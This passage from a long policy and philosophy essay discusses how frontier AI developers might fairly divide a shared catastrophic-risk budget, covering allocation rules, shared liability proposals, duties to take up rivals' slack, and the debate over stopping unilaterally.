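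Under shares by past contribution, the risk a developer has already taken counts against its share. The permitted total over the two years is 2 percent, or 0.40 percent for each developer. Developer A used all of its share last year, so it would have to stop entirely this year. Developer E used 0.05 percent and has 0.35 percent left, nearly three times the risk it planned to take.

This last rule is much easier to defend for carbon than for catastrophic risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 has been warming the planet ever since, but if a developer takes a 0.40 percent risk of catastrophe in a year and no catastrophe happens, that risk is over. A's rivals could still say that A got its lead by endangering everyone and should not profit from it. They could also point to lasting effects, such as dangerous methods that A published or a race that A started. These are real grounds for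 asking more of A, but they are different from a stock of pollution, and last year's probability of disaster does not measure them.

In an auction, developers' bids would decide how the budget is divided. A regulator could sell 100 permits, each allowing 0.01 of a percentage point of risk for a year. If a permit sold for 50 million dollars and each developer bought in proportion to its compute, A would pay 2 billion dollars for 40 permits and E would pay 250 million for five. The risks would be the same as under grandfathering, but the public would receive 5 billion dollars. A developer with better safeguards could run more compute on each permit and so could afford to bid more, which is an advantage over the other rules. Of these rules, an auction also comes closest to treating the budget as belonging to the people at risk, particularly if the government divides the proceeds among them.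 However, the richest company might buy permits mainly to keep them from its rivals, so a regulator would probably have to cap purchases.

A developer acting alone cannot hold an auction. It can work out its share under the other four rules, at least roughly, but it then has to pick one, and every developer will be tempted by the rule that suits it. A would favor grandfathering, and E would favor the rule based on history. Under all four rules, however, A and B must each cut their planned risk by at least 60 percent. The rules differ on how much further A and B should go and whether D and E have to cut at all. Those differences do not justify the largest developers in delaying the cuts that all four rules require.

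### The objection from smaller firms

Smaller AI companies objected in September 2026 to leading executives' calls for a slowdown. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, argues that a privately arranged blanket slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, advises scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that rivals that can no longer compete on quality may have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

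David Bellamy makes the most specific version of the complaint. He works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market.

These critics are right about grandfathering. Under that rule, a company with no past use gets no share, so a sixth developer could enter only by buying one. Suspicion is also fair when the companies proposing a rule would gain from it.

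But their objection does not apply equally to every kind of limit. Bellamy assumes that everyone stops at once, wherever they are. If the limit were instead a ceiling on capability at today's frontier, his institute could keep training, and by his own estimate it would catch up in about six months. Similarly, under a limit on risk, a company whose models are well short of dangerous capabilities would have little risk to cut, so it could go on improving its products while the leaders held back. Under equal shares or shares by past contribution, smaller developers would even gain room, and the leaders would lose it.

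Defenders of a shared budget can use this reply only if they accept that existing shares must shrink when a new developer arrives. If a sixth company reaches the frontier, each equal share falls from 0.20 to 0.17 percent, and if the other five refuse to reduce theirs, the total exceeds the limit. A safety budget does restrict how many companies can do dangerous things at once. Critics can reasonably demand that the restriction not depend on who arrived first, and auctioning shares or regularly redistributing them would partly meet that demand. But it is unreasonable to demand unlimited entry if each entrant adds to everyone's risk of death.

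The objection has even less force against restraint by one leading developer. When A holds back alone, B to E can catch up, and customers who want a stronger model can go to them. There is a similar difference in law. WKAR reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI), alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. A company that slows down without an agreement has not done what the suit alleges.

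### Dividing the bill for a catastrophe

One proposal for AI does include a worked-out rule for dividing a burden among developers, although it divides the cost of a catastrophe and does not limit the risk. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025), then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the fact that no single company could pay for a large enough disaster, citing an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. A company can lose at most everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that. Friedman would make all the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible company could not.

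Each company would pay in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on the company's compute, the size of its models (measured in parameters) and its revenue from AI products. He compares the formula to the one the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge banks, and the scheme to the state guaranty funds that step in when an insurer fails.

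Suppose, with invented figures again, that developer C causes 500 billion dollars of damage and can pay only 100 billion. If compute alone determined riskiness, the other four would divide the remaining 400 billion in the ratio 40 : 30 : 10 : 5. A would owe about 188 billion dollars, B 141 billion, D 47 billion and E 24 billion. If A had already halved its compute, it would owe about 123 billion. So A has a reason to use less compute and to watch what C does. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, audit one another, and perhaps set up mutual insurance funds like those of large US law firms. If there were any doubt that they could legally cooperate in this way, he would add an explicit antitrust exemption.

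C might be more careless if it knew that others would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay nothing until C has spent everything it has. He sees a drawback: C might be close to an important advance in safety when it went bankrupt, and its staff and technology might end up with someone less scrupulous. He therefore considers alternatives, such as setting a fixed sum above which the others start to pay, or treating their payments as loans to C. He also argues that the public already bears the consequences of some carelessness, and that if C's rivals bore them instead, they could at least put pressure on C. I think this is right, but it assumes that A can find out what C is doing inside C's data centres.

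The formula has a serious weakness as a rule of fair division, because compute, parameters and revenue all measure a company's size. If A doubled its spending on testing and made its models far safer, its charge under the formula would stay the same. The proposal rewards developers for being small, and will reward them for being careful only if someone finds a measure of care that companies cannot easily game. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman leaves room for other designs and names the scheme's membership and triggering events as further questions to settle.

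The scheme also depends on courts finding C liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Even if they do, a 16-trillion-dollar disaster might well bankrupt all five developers, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or to claim. Shared liability therefore works best for large but survivable disasters. The worst outcomes that a safety budget is meant to cover would still need a limit set in advance.

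The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill by Tsalidis (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, would divide costs differently, by authorizing joint and several liability across the AI value chain. Under this rule, an injured person can generally recover the full sum from any one of the liable parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. This makes it easier for victims to get paid, but it spreads the cost only among companies involved with the same product. A rival with no involvement would owe nothing, so it would have no new reason to care how its competitors behave.

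### What carries over from carbon to AI

As with carbon emissions, many parties gain from frontier AI development, while the danger falls on everyone and crosses national borders. Juvshik calls climate change a particularly close parallel for this reason. The carbon debate also shows that fair shares can be worth arguing about before any institution has assigned them, and that a seemingly neutral rule can favour the parties who are already ahead.

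The most familiar climate examples, though, concern one driver among billions, whereas a frontier developer is more like a large country. *Mitigation Duties* (Bourban, 2023) assigns specific climate duties to five families of agents, both individual and collective, and the duties of collective agents are the better comparison. A handful of developers can negotiate with each other, but each also knows exactly which rule would favour it, and a single merger or new entrant changes everyone's share.

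Shue's distinction carries over only in part. Nobody needs to train a frontier model to survive, so a developer has no claim to a minimum share like a poor family's claim to cooking fuel. A developer's fair share could be zero. The risk of bankruptcy would not give a company such a claim, because the law routinely imposes that hardship on companies. Users have something like a subsistence claim when, for example, they are patients whose hospital relies on an AI system. Their claim would protect the continued use of that system but would not justify training its successor.

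Competition makes the burden of a fair share harder to calculate. If A trains less, its customers may leave and B may take the lead, whereas a person who drives less gives their neighbour no commercial advantage. A therefore loses more by keeping to its share alone than it would if everyone complied. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots, then concluded that it was "happening whether I do it or not" and decided to take part. Musk evidently felt that his restraint had put him at a disadvantage without changing the outcome. Restraint might equally lead rivals to hold back, in which case a developer that kept to its share would improve safety by more than the table shows.

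The risk from a given amount of compute also depends on how careful the developer is, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In the invented case, A's planned risk of 1.00 percent assumes that its safeguards are no better than anyone else's. If A could reduce its risk per unit of compute by 70 percent, its total would fall to 0.30 percent, and it would meet its share under the ability rule with all its chips still running. E, with 5 percent of the compute, would impose as much risk as C if its risk per unit of compute were three times as high. Dividing up risk instead of compute would account for these differences and let each developer choose between training less and protecting better. But someone would have to measure the risk, and companies would have every reason to claim that their safeguards had worked.

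The hardest part of the carbon-budget comparison to apply to AI is the idea that the parties are entitled to shares at all. Everyone has some claim to use the atmosphere, and the people who divide up a carbon budget are largely the people who will live with the warming, but the people who bear the risk of an AI catastrophe are mostly not developers, and no one has asked them what risk they accept. A defender of fair shares can reply that we allow airlines and chemical plants to impose small risks on strangers because the public benefits and a legitimate authority has set the terms. That is a good answer if such an authority has set the AI safety budget. Otherwise, a developer that keeps to 0.2 percent is only following a number that it or its industry chose, and it cannot tell the public that it has a right to impose that risk.

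## What a developer owes when others exceed their shares

When some developers exceed their fair shares, the rest can keep to theirs and let the total exceed the limit, or they can use less than their shares to make up for the excess. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in connection with famine relief, and their usual test case is a child drowning in a shallow pond.

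### Two rescuers and two children

Two children are drowning. Jane and John pass by, and each could save one child but would ruin a pair of shoes. John walks away. Jane wades in, saves one child, and could still save the other.

Peter Singer's view implies that Jane must. *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* gives the principle he proposed in 1972, that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. Jane's shoes matter less than a child's life, whatever John does. Singer knew that if £5 from every affluent person would be enough, some readers would find it unfair for conscientious people to give more because others give nothing. As Finley (2023) recounts in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, he answered that by giving more than £5 he would prevent more suffering.

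Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, objects that this kind of morality makes unfair demands on the people who comply with it. He proposes a "compliance condition", which DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, sets out in full. A moral principle should not demand more of people as they expect others to comply less. It also should not demand more of anyone than it would if everyone complied from now on and the rest of that person's situation stayed the same. To apply the condition, Jane works out how well off she would be if John helped. She must then do as much good as she can in the real world without ending up worse off than that.

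The condition therefore limits Jane's sacrifice, not the number of children she saves. If her shoes are already ruined and the second rescue requires no further sacrifice, she must save the second child. To make the case harder, DiGiovanni gives her an expensive watch, which she will ruin if she reaches for the second child while holding the first. If John had helped, she would have lost only her shoes, so under the compliance condition she may leave the second child in the water. *Give Till It Hurts?* credits Richard Arneson with a larger version, in which a hundred people are drowning near Mel and ninety-nine other bystanders. The bystanders have a hundred life-preservers between them. If the other ninety-nine did nothing, Mel could strictly speaking stop after throwing one, although each further throw would take only seconds.

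Murphy's readers disagree about whether he accepts such results. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, says he does. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, say he allows that the condition may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would apply to emergencies that keep recurring. A developer that decides every year how much risk to impose is in a situation closer to a recurring emergency.

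Murphy defends the limit by arguing that the duty to help belongs to a group, which includes everyone able to help. Each member owes a fair share of the group's task, so Jane's share stays the same when John leaves. Zofia Stemplowska, an Oxford political theorist, replied in 2016 that one can accept the group duty and still divide it again whenever someone drops out. On her view, if ten adults stand by a pond where ten children are drowning and five of the adults leave, each remaining adult must rescue two children.

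To avoid this conclusion, Murphy has to fix the division at a particular moment. Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue that any moment is arbitrary, since people may reach the pond at different times. They add that if one adult quickly saves all ten children, a fixed division would leave the other nine adults with a duty to save children who are already safe. If those duties lapse because nobody is left to save, what each person owes already depends on what others do.

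David Miller, another Oxford political theorist, defends a related limit in *Taking up the slack?* (Miller 2013), for cases where agents can avert a harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly. If a fallen tree had kept John from the pond, nobody would be to blame for failing in a duty. But John is a moral agent, so the second child remains his responsibility, and it would be wrong to shift that burden to Jane. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Miller thinks that Jane still has a humanitarian obligation to help, though not a duty of justice. The distinction matters because many philosophers think that a state may enforce duties of justice but not humanitarian ones.

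Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that people do not normally refuse to help a victim because someone else is to blame. In their example, a criminal uses a sick dog to infect five people with rabies, and five others stumble on an infected dog. All ten deserve the same chance of timely treatment.

The philosopher Anja Karnein reached a similar conclusion in 2014. She grants that taking up the slack can be unfair and that John stays responsible for his part, but she thinks neither point settles what Jane owes the child. In her view, the unfairness is between Jane and John. Finley is inclined to agree, and argues that John wrongs both the child he fails to save and Jane, who has to do his work.

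Horton takes a position between Murphy's and Singer's. He thinks unfairness counts against a duty to do more, but how much it counts depends on the size of the extra sacrifice. When a child's life is at stake and Jane would have to sacrifice only a little more, unfairness is a very weak objection. If the extra sacrifice were large enough, the objection might prevail even though the benefit to others was still great.

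### When rivals leave only part of a share

In the earlier invented example, five developers divide a limit of 1 percent a year equally, at 0.2 percent each. If four of them impose 0.22 percent each instead, they use 0.88 percent between them and leave about 0.12 percent for the fifth.

If the fifth developer applies Murphy's limit to its own case, it stays at 0.2 percent and the total is 1.08 percent. If it follows Stemplowska and divides the task again, it cuts to 0.12 percent and the total is 1 percent.

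| Risk of each of the four rivals | Left for the fifth | Total if the fifth stays at 0.2% | Total if the fifth takes up the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 0.20% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 0.22% | 0.12% | 1.08% | 1.00% |
| 0.25% | 0 | 1.20% | 1.00% |
| 0.30% | Nothing (0.20 points over) | 1.40% | 1.20% |

Each of the four rivals in the second row exceeds its share by only 10 percent, but the fifth developer loses 40 percent of its own share because it has to make up for all four. If there were ten developers and nine exceeded their shares by 10 percent, the remaining one would lose 90 percent of its share. The loss is much smaller when another developer also complies. If two of the five comply and the other three are each at 0.22 percent, 0.34 percent is left, which gives the two 0.17 percent each.

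It also matters when a developer learns about the excess. Suppose the fifth developer spreads its 0.2 percent evenly over the year and discovers in July that its rivals are on course for 0.22 percent each. It has already used 0.10 percent, so it has only 0.02 percent left for the remaining six months and must cut its planned risk for those months by four fifths. A fixed budget period does at least let Murphy divide the task on the first day of the period, which is a less arbitrary moment than any he has at the pond.

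If the four rivals each impose a risk of 0.25 percent, they use up the whole limit, and the fifth developer can keep the total within it only by imposing no risk at all. In practice, the fifth would act as if it had an absolute duty to stop, but it would be stopping because of how much risk the rivals impose. If they each went back to 0.22 percent the next year, the fifth could start again at 0.12 percent.

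Singer's principle does not imply exactly these numbers. A cut from 0.12 percent to 0.04 does as much good as a cut from 0.20 to 0.12, so anyone who weighs only the harm prevented against the developer's sacrifice would tell it to go below 0.12 percent whenever the further sacrifice was small enough. Stopping at exactly what is left of the budget makes sense only if the limit has some authority, for instance because a body entitled to speak for the people at risk has decided that they will accept at most 1 percent.

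Dividing the task again can also cancel the extra restraint of a developer that does more than its share. Suppose all five developers are at 0.2 percent and the fifth stops. The total falls to 0.8 percent. If the other four then divide the 1 percent among themselves, each may rise to 0.25 percent, which returns the total to 1 percent. The displacement is 1 even though everybody has followed the rules. A developer that wants its restraint to lower the total has to retire its share so that the others can't use it, as an environmental group might buy a pollution permit and leave it unused.

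Stemplowska's approach works for a safety budget only if a developer's share shrinks when others exceed theirs and does not grow when others use less than theirs. This asymmetry may be justified by a difference from the pond case. Once one adult has saved all ten children, the others are free to go because there is nothing left to do, whereas a total risk of 0.8 percent still leaves a lot of risk to reduce.

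### Imposing a risk and failing to help

Jane and John did not put the children in the water, but a frontier developer is itself a source of the danger. When it holds back, it refrains from endangering the public rather than rescuing them from someone else.

Murphy designed his limit for beneficence, the duty to promote other people's well-being, and not for duties of this kind. On a constraint against killing, he writes that "we are not in it together, but each on our own". He compares asking for a fair distribution of the burden of not killing to asking four parents from two unconnected families to treat all their children fairly as one group. The compliance condition is likewise worded to cover only "agent-neutral" principles, which, as DiGiovanni explains, give everyone a common aim. Relieving poverty is such an aim, whereas a prohibition on killing, as philosophers usually understand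 it, gives each person the separate aim of not being a killer.

A developer therefore cannot cite Murphy to defend its 0.2 percent, but this does not prove that it must take up the slack. If each of us bears the duty not to harm individually, then rivals' conduct seems neither to loosen nor to tighten a developer's own limit. Other people's reckless driving does not normally lower the speed at which I may drive. If imposing a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe on the public is wrong, it was already wrong when rivals kept to their shares, and if it was permissible then, it is unclear why their excess should make it wrong.

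What the developer owes depends on why its 0.2 percent share was permissible. Suppose a legitimate authority had accepted a total risk of 1 percent on the public's behalf in return for the benefits of AI. The developer's share would then be permitted only as part of that 1 percent. Once its rivals have used 0.88 percent, no one has permitted the last 0.08 percentage points of the risk the fifth developer planned to take.

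The developer could reply that the authority gave it 0.2 percent outright, so only the rivals have broken the terms. It would be right if the authority granted fixed shares and punished whoever exceeded them, but an authority could instead make every share depend on the total. The authority should say in advance which rule applies. Fixed shares give companies more certainty, while shares that depend on the total protect the public better when punishment is slow, which seems likely in an industry that spans several countries. Developers currently have neither kind of permission.

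Restraint can at most reduce a developer's own risk to zero. If its four rivals are at 0.3 percent each, the total is still 1.2 percent after the fifth developer stops. The fifth developer could also help in other ways, for example by giving its rivals its safety research or paying for independent tests of their models. Such help is rescue in the ordinary sense, and here Murphy's limit applies as he meant it. The developer could reasonably say that it owes only a fair share of the cost of making its rivals' systems safe, although Singer and Stemplowska would ask for more.

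### Whether slack-taking rewards defectors

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a practical objection to principles like Singer's. If everyone knows that conscientious people will make up for those who do too little, someone tempted to contribute nothing can tell himself that the outcome will be the same without him. For example, if John knows that Jane will save both children, he can walk away with an easier mind.

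A shared safety budget makes this temptation stronger. Suppose the fifth developer announces that it will always use only what the others leave. Its rivals can then each go from 0.20 to 0.25 percent while the total stays at 1 percent. A rival at 0.25 percent could truthfully tell a regulator that its excess had not raised the total risk, even as it took customers from the only developer holding back. The announcement would remove one of the few reasons the rivals had for staying at 0.20 percent.

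Finley answers Cohen by separating two meanings of "expect", to predict and to require. We may predict that John will do nothing and still require him to do his part, and Jane's help does not excuse him. That settles the moral point, but Finley concedes that he has no answer if Cohen's worry is merely psychological. For AI companies, the psychological or commercial version is the serious one, since a company may accept the blame if it also wins the market.

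Refusing to offset the others' excess would be a weak deterrent, though. It would deter only rivals that care whether the total is 1.00 or 1.08 percent, and those rivals would probably not have exceeded their shares. It might work better if exceeding the limit alarmed governments into acting against the rivals responsible. A developer that refuses for this reason is using the public's exposure to danger as leverage, and it would need good evidence that governments would respond.

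Finley describes a real rescue effort in which one party did far more than the others. In 2013 a boat carrying around 500 migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy sent its navy on a search and rescue mission, Mare Nostrum, which people credit with saving some 200,000 lives in a year. Italy appealed to the rest of the European Union because of the cost, and the EU's border agency took over with Operation Triton, which critics say concentrated on policing the border. Thousands of people a year have continued to die or go missing crossing from northern Africa. Italy's effort did not shame its neighbours into matching it, which gives Cohen some support, but it was the migrants who suffered when Italy stopped.

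*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, gives the main reply to the complaint about defectors. It argues that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings any more than we should, and that their suffering is much more serious than ours would be. Once John has left, either Jane loses her watch or the child drowns, and the child has done nothing to deserve that. The public has a stronger claim against the fifth developer than the child has against Jane, because the developer profits from the activity that endangers the public. The developer has a complaint against the other four, but it may not recover its loss from people who took nothing from it, as it would by insisting on 0.2 percent when only 0.12 percent is left.

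The developer still has a grievance against its rivals. Murphy denies that a rule of taking up the slack is unfair in the usual sense, since it treats everyone alike. Horton counters with the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month when the first is over. The prisoner can rightly call this unfair even if the warden does the same to every other inmate. Horton thinks the burdens of a common task should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, including those who do not.

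If the overspending is large, each rival can try to answer the grievance by pointing to what the others spent. Suppose all four are at 0.3 percent and the fifth has stopped. Rival B could say that if it alone had kept to 0.2 percent, the four would still have used 1.1 percent and left nothing for the fifth, so B took nothing from it. Finley discusses a pond case with the same structure. Six children are drowning, and each of three adults can save two easily or three at most. Smith and Jones save none, so the third adult saves three instead of two. Jones argues that if she had helped and Smith had not, the third adult would still have had to save three.

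Finley rejects Jones's excuse. He argues that people share the blame for an unfair burden if their own culpable failure, together with similar failures by others, was enough to impose it. Jones could have shown that she was willing to do her part, and she did not. By this standard, all four rivals have wronged the fifth developer.

The developer could then ask for compensation, which is where Karnein thinks the unfairness should count. If the four rivals took 0.22 percent each this year, next year's shares could be 0.18 percent for each rival and 0.28 percent for the fifth developer. The total would still be 1 percent, and the fifth developer would get back the 0.08 percentage points it gave up. It might not get back the customers and researchers it had lost in the meantime, so full compensation would probably have to include money. No institution can currently order either remedy.

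In an article about states that host refugees when other states refuse to, Stemplowska argues that the duty to do more than one's fair share is always enforceable. If that holds for companies too, a government could compel the fifth developer to cut to 0.12 percent. A government with power over all five should restrain the four that broke the limit. But if those four were based abroad, it could reach only the fifth, and Stemplowska's view would then support coercing the one developer that had complied. The developer would object, and its rivals would benefit. Still, if the developer owes the cut to the people at risk, its past compliance does not release it from that duty.

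### How much cost a company may refuse

Almost nobody thinks a person must give up everything she has for strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that many kinds of moral theories are criticized as too demanding. One such theory lets you refuse to die for two strangers but requires you to die for three. Finley deliberately leaves open how much slack people must take up. Under Horton's approach, the size of the sacrifice is crucial, and for a developer it could vary enormously. Cutting from 0.20 to 0.12 percent might mean postponing one model by some months, while cutting to zero would mean leaving the frontier.

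A company has less room to refuse than Jane. She is only failing to help, and most people think we must give up much more to avoid harming others than to rescue them. Even if Jane may keep her savings rather than spend them all to save a stranger, she may not kill a stranger to keep them.

The best-known defence of personal freedom from morality's demands does not fit a company well either. As DiGiovanni recounts, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people define themselves through their commitments to friends, family, causes and creative work, and that a morality which forces them to abandon these is deeply flawed. A company has no friends or family. Its losses matter because of what they do to its staff, investors and customers, and most of those people could recover from the end of a product line. *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* argues for parity between the obligations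 of group agents and those of individuals, but parity does not by itself give companies the protection Williams sought for people.

Some invented figures show the scale. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, cutting the annual risk by 0.08 percentage points prevents about 800,000 deaths a year in expectation. If the cut costs the company 10 billion dollars in profit, that is 12,500 dollars per death prevented. Governments commonly accept costs of millions of dollars to prevent one death on the roads or at work.

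These figures support more restraint than a defender of slack-taking may want. If stopping completely cost the company 200 billion dollars, it would prevent about two million deaths in expectation at 100,000 dollars each, which is still cheap. The calculation would be almost the same if every rival kept to its share, so it doesn't support stopping at 0.12 percent any more than stopping at 0.20.

To refuse the cut because of its cost, a company would need to argue either that the risk estimate is too high or that its rivals would respond by taking more risk. If the real risk were a thousandth of the stated one, the cut would prevent 800 deaths at 12.5 million dollars each, and a refusal would be much easier to defend. If rivals added back 0.04 of the 0.08 points, the cost per death prevented would only double, to 25,000 dollars. They would have to cancel nearly the whole cut before the cost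 became a good reason to refuse it.

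## The case for stopping whatever rivals do

A company that calculates the cost of preventing each death assumes it is allowed to keep endangering people if stopping costs enough. Some people reject that assumption and think a developer that believes its work might kill everyone must stop, even if its rivals continue and there is room left in the shared safety budget.

Jacob Coxon did roughly this as an individual. On 9 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend),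 replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. But Hubinger was still an Anthropic employee and believed the company was trying its best.

### What SURA means

The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes this view, named it SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in "Against SURA", a post on the forum LessWrong from about the end of October 2026. He defined it as the idea that this is the only ethical course for people, companies and countries, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Under SURA, as he describes it, companies that worry about alignment must stop even if they expect others to keep racing. Their employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that share the worry should ban or heavily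 restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, do not.

Defenders of stopping do not accept all of this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a narrower idea in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). On this view, someone who believes their frontier company is recklessly building potentially world-ending technology should leave at once and explain the danger to the media and governments. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote a reply to Alexander, thinks that few people hold the full version and that even a version with some fallback is a minority position. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that a company could pause conditionally and move its staff to other work.

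The disputed part is the "no plan" clause, but the duty to stop does not depend on it. A company could stop training and still prepare for its rivals to continue, for instance by publishing its safety research and pressing for a treaty.

### Risk without consent

On the fair-share view, a developer has trouble explaining who gave it permission to impose even a 0.2 percent risk. Defenders of stopping can make it their main argument that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent is wrong, unless a legitimate authority has accepted the risk for them or exposing them is the only way to protect them from something worse. No such authority has accepted the risk from frontier AI, and a rival's recklessness does not give a developer permission to impose it.

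People at the AI companies themselves estimate that the risk is serious. According to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 percent. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in a decade is equivalent to about 1.05 percent a year. If five developers contributed to that risk equally and independently, each would impose a risk of about 0.21 percent a year. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is about 17 million expected deaths a year from each company.

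A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without her consent, even if the operation would probably do her good. By the same reasoning, AI developers need people's consent to expose them to the gamble, even if Amodei's promise of a world without poverty or disease arguably makes it a good one for them. NDTV makes the milder point that such a decision arguably deserves a more democratic process. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, raises the possibility that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs, in which case the people bearing the risk would not be the ones who stood to gain.

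Nobody can ask 8.3 billion people whether they accept the risk, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would also forbid airlines. The best available substitute is a decision by governments that answer to the people at risk. Opinion polls are a weaker substitute, but they do not suggest that the public has tacitly agreed. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of US voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But the same voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, and Americans are about one in 25 of the people exposed.

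A patient with a disease that AI might cure has not consented to a delay either. A defender of stopping has to answer that endangering people is worse than failing to help them. Most people believe this, but it means the consent argument depends on an older moral distinction.

### If I don't, someone else will

Developers commonly answer that stopping would change nothing, because another company would build the same system. According to NDTV, perhaps the most important reason the race continues is that each company thinks someone will get there anyway and that it had better be the responsible one.

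This is partly a factual claim that displacement is about 1. In the earlier example of five developers at 0.5 percent each, if the fifth stops, the total falls by about half a percentage point. To cancel that, each of the other four would have to go up to about 0.63 percent in response. Rivals may be unable to do this if they are already moving as fast as their chips and staff allow.

A company that stops can still help its rivals replace it. In the case of unequal compute, developer C held 15 percent of the chips. If C stops and sells its chips to the other four developers, their compute rises by about 18 percent, and if risk is proportional to compute, total risk stays the same. To reduce the total, C has to keep the chips, perhaps to serve customers with its existing models or to do safety research. It cannot, however, keep its researchers from joining a rival.

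Suppose rivals really would do all the work a developer gave up. The philosopher Jonathan Glover considered whether this kind of replacement excuses taking part in harmful work in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he refused. Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he allowed that the excuse can work if the harm would be the same either way. But he thought people who rely on it tend to overlook side effects, such as the encouragement their participation gives others.

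Bernard Williams had used a similar case two years earlier to argue against judging acts by consequences alone. George, a chemist with a family to support, hates chemical warfare but is offered a job researching it. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work more zealously. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thought this left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to prevent others from doing. Glover suspected that refusals like George's were a way to look after one's own virtue.

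That suspicion has more force against George than against the argument from consent, which is about the people in danger. A hired killer doesn't answer his victim's complaint by saying that his client would have found someone else. Mowshowitz completely rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when it is applied to AI. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between building frontier models and using them, because one customer's subscription contributes very little compared with working directly on the dangerous system.

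Alexander makes other comparisons in a reply to Buterin, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He says he would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Nor would he ask good people to quit Twitter or stop supporting the less bad political party. In each case he would prefer a mutual settlement, but if that fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to give up alone.

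These comparisons mostly leave out a distinctive danger of AI, which is that it may harm whoever wins the race. A Ukrainian victory would not threaten to kill Ukrainians, but a careful developer that wins may still lose control of what it has built. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, since they endanger everyone, whoever owns them. But countries keep them to deter enemies from using theirs, and one company's dangerous AI does not obviously deter another company from building one.

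In one of Pace's replacement analogies, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that foils the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The answer is easy mainly because the government can stop both groups, whereas a developer deciding whether to stop has no such power over its rivals. Pace's last example fits better. An employee's company worked on AI safety while another firm built a doomsday device. Now the employee's company is building one too, arguing that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether the employee should stay or quit and condemn both companies.

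### A warning that costs something

When a company sells a product it calls a threat to humanity, critics can dismiss the warning as marketing. Stopping would make the warning more credible, because the company would give up revenue it would want to keep if it were only pretending to worry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company sincerely believes in the danger. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones issue public warnings, a warning should raise her estimate only to 27 percent. If 30 percent of sincere companies but only 1 percent of insincere ones would stop work, a stop should raise her estimate from 20 percent to 88 percent.

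Coxon's resignation had some of this force. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic were due to vest and pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from the company's valuation. Antonin reports more than 115 million views. According to Shor, AI's importance to voters then rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came and asked questions such as how much time was left. Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

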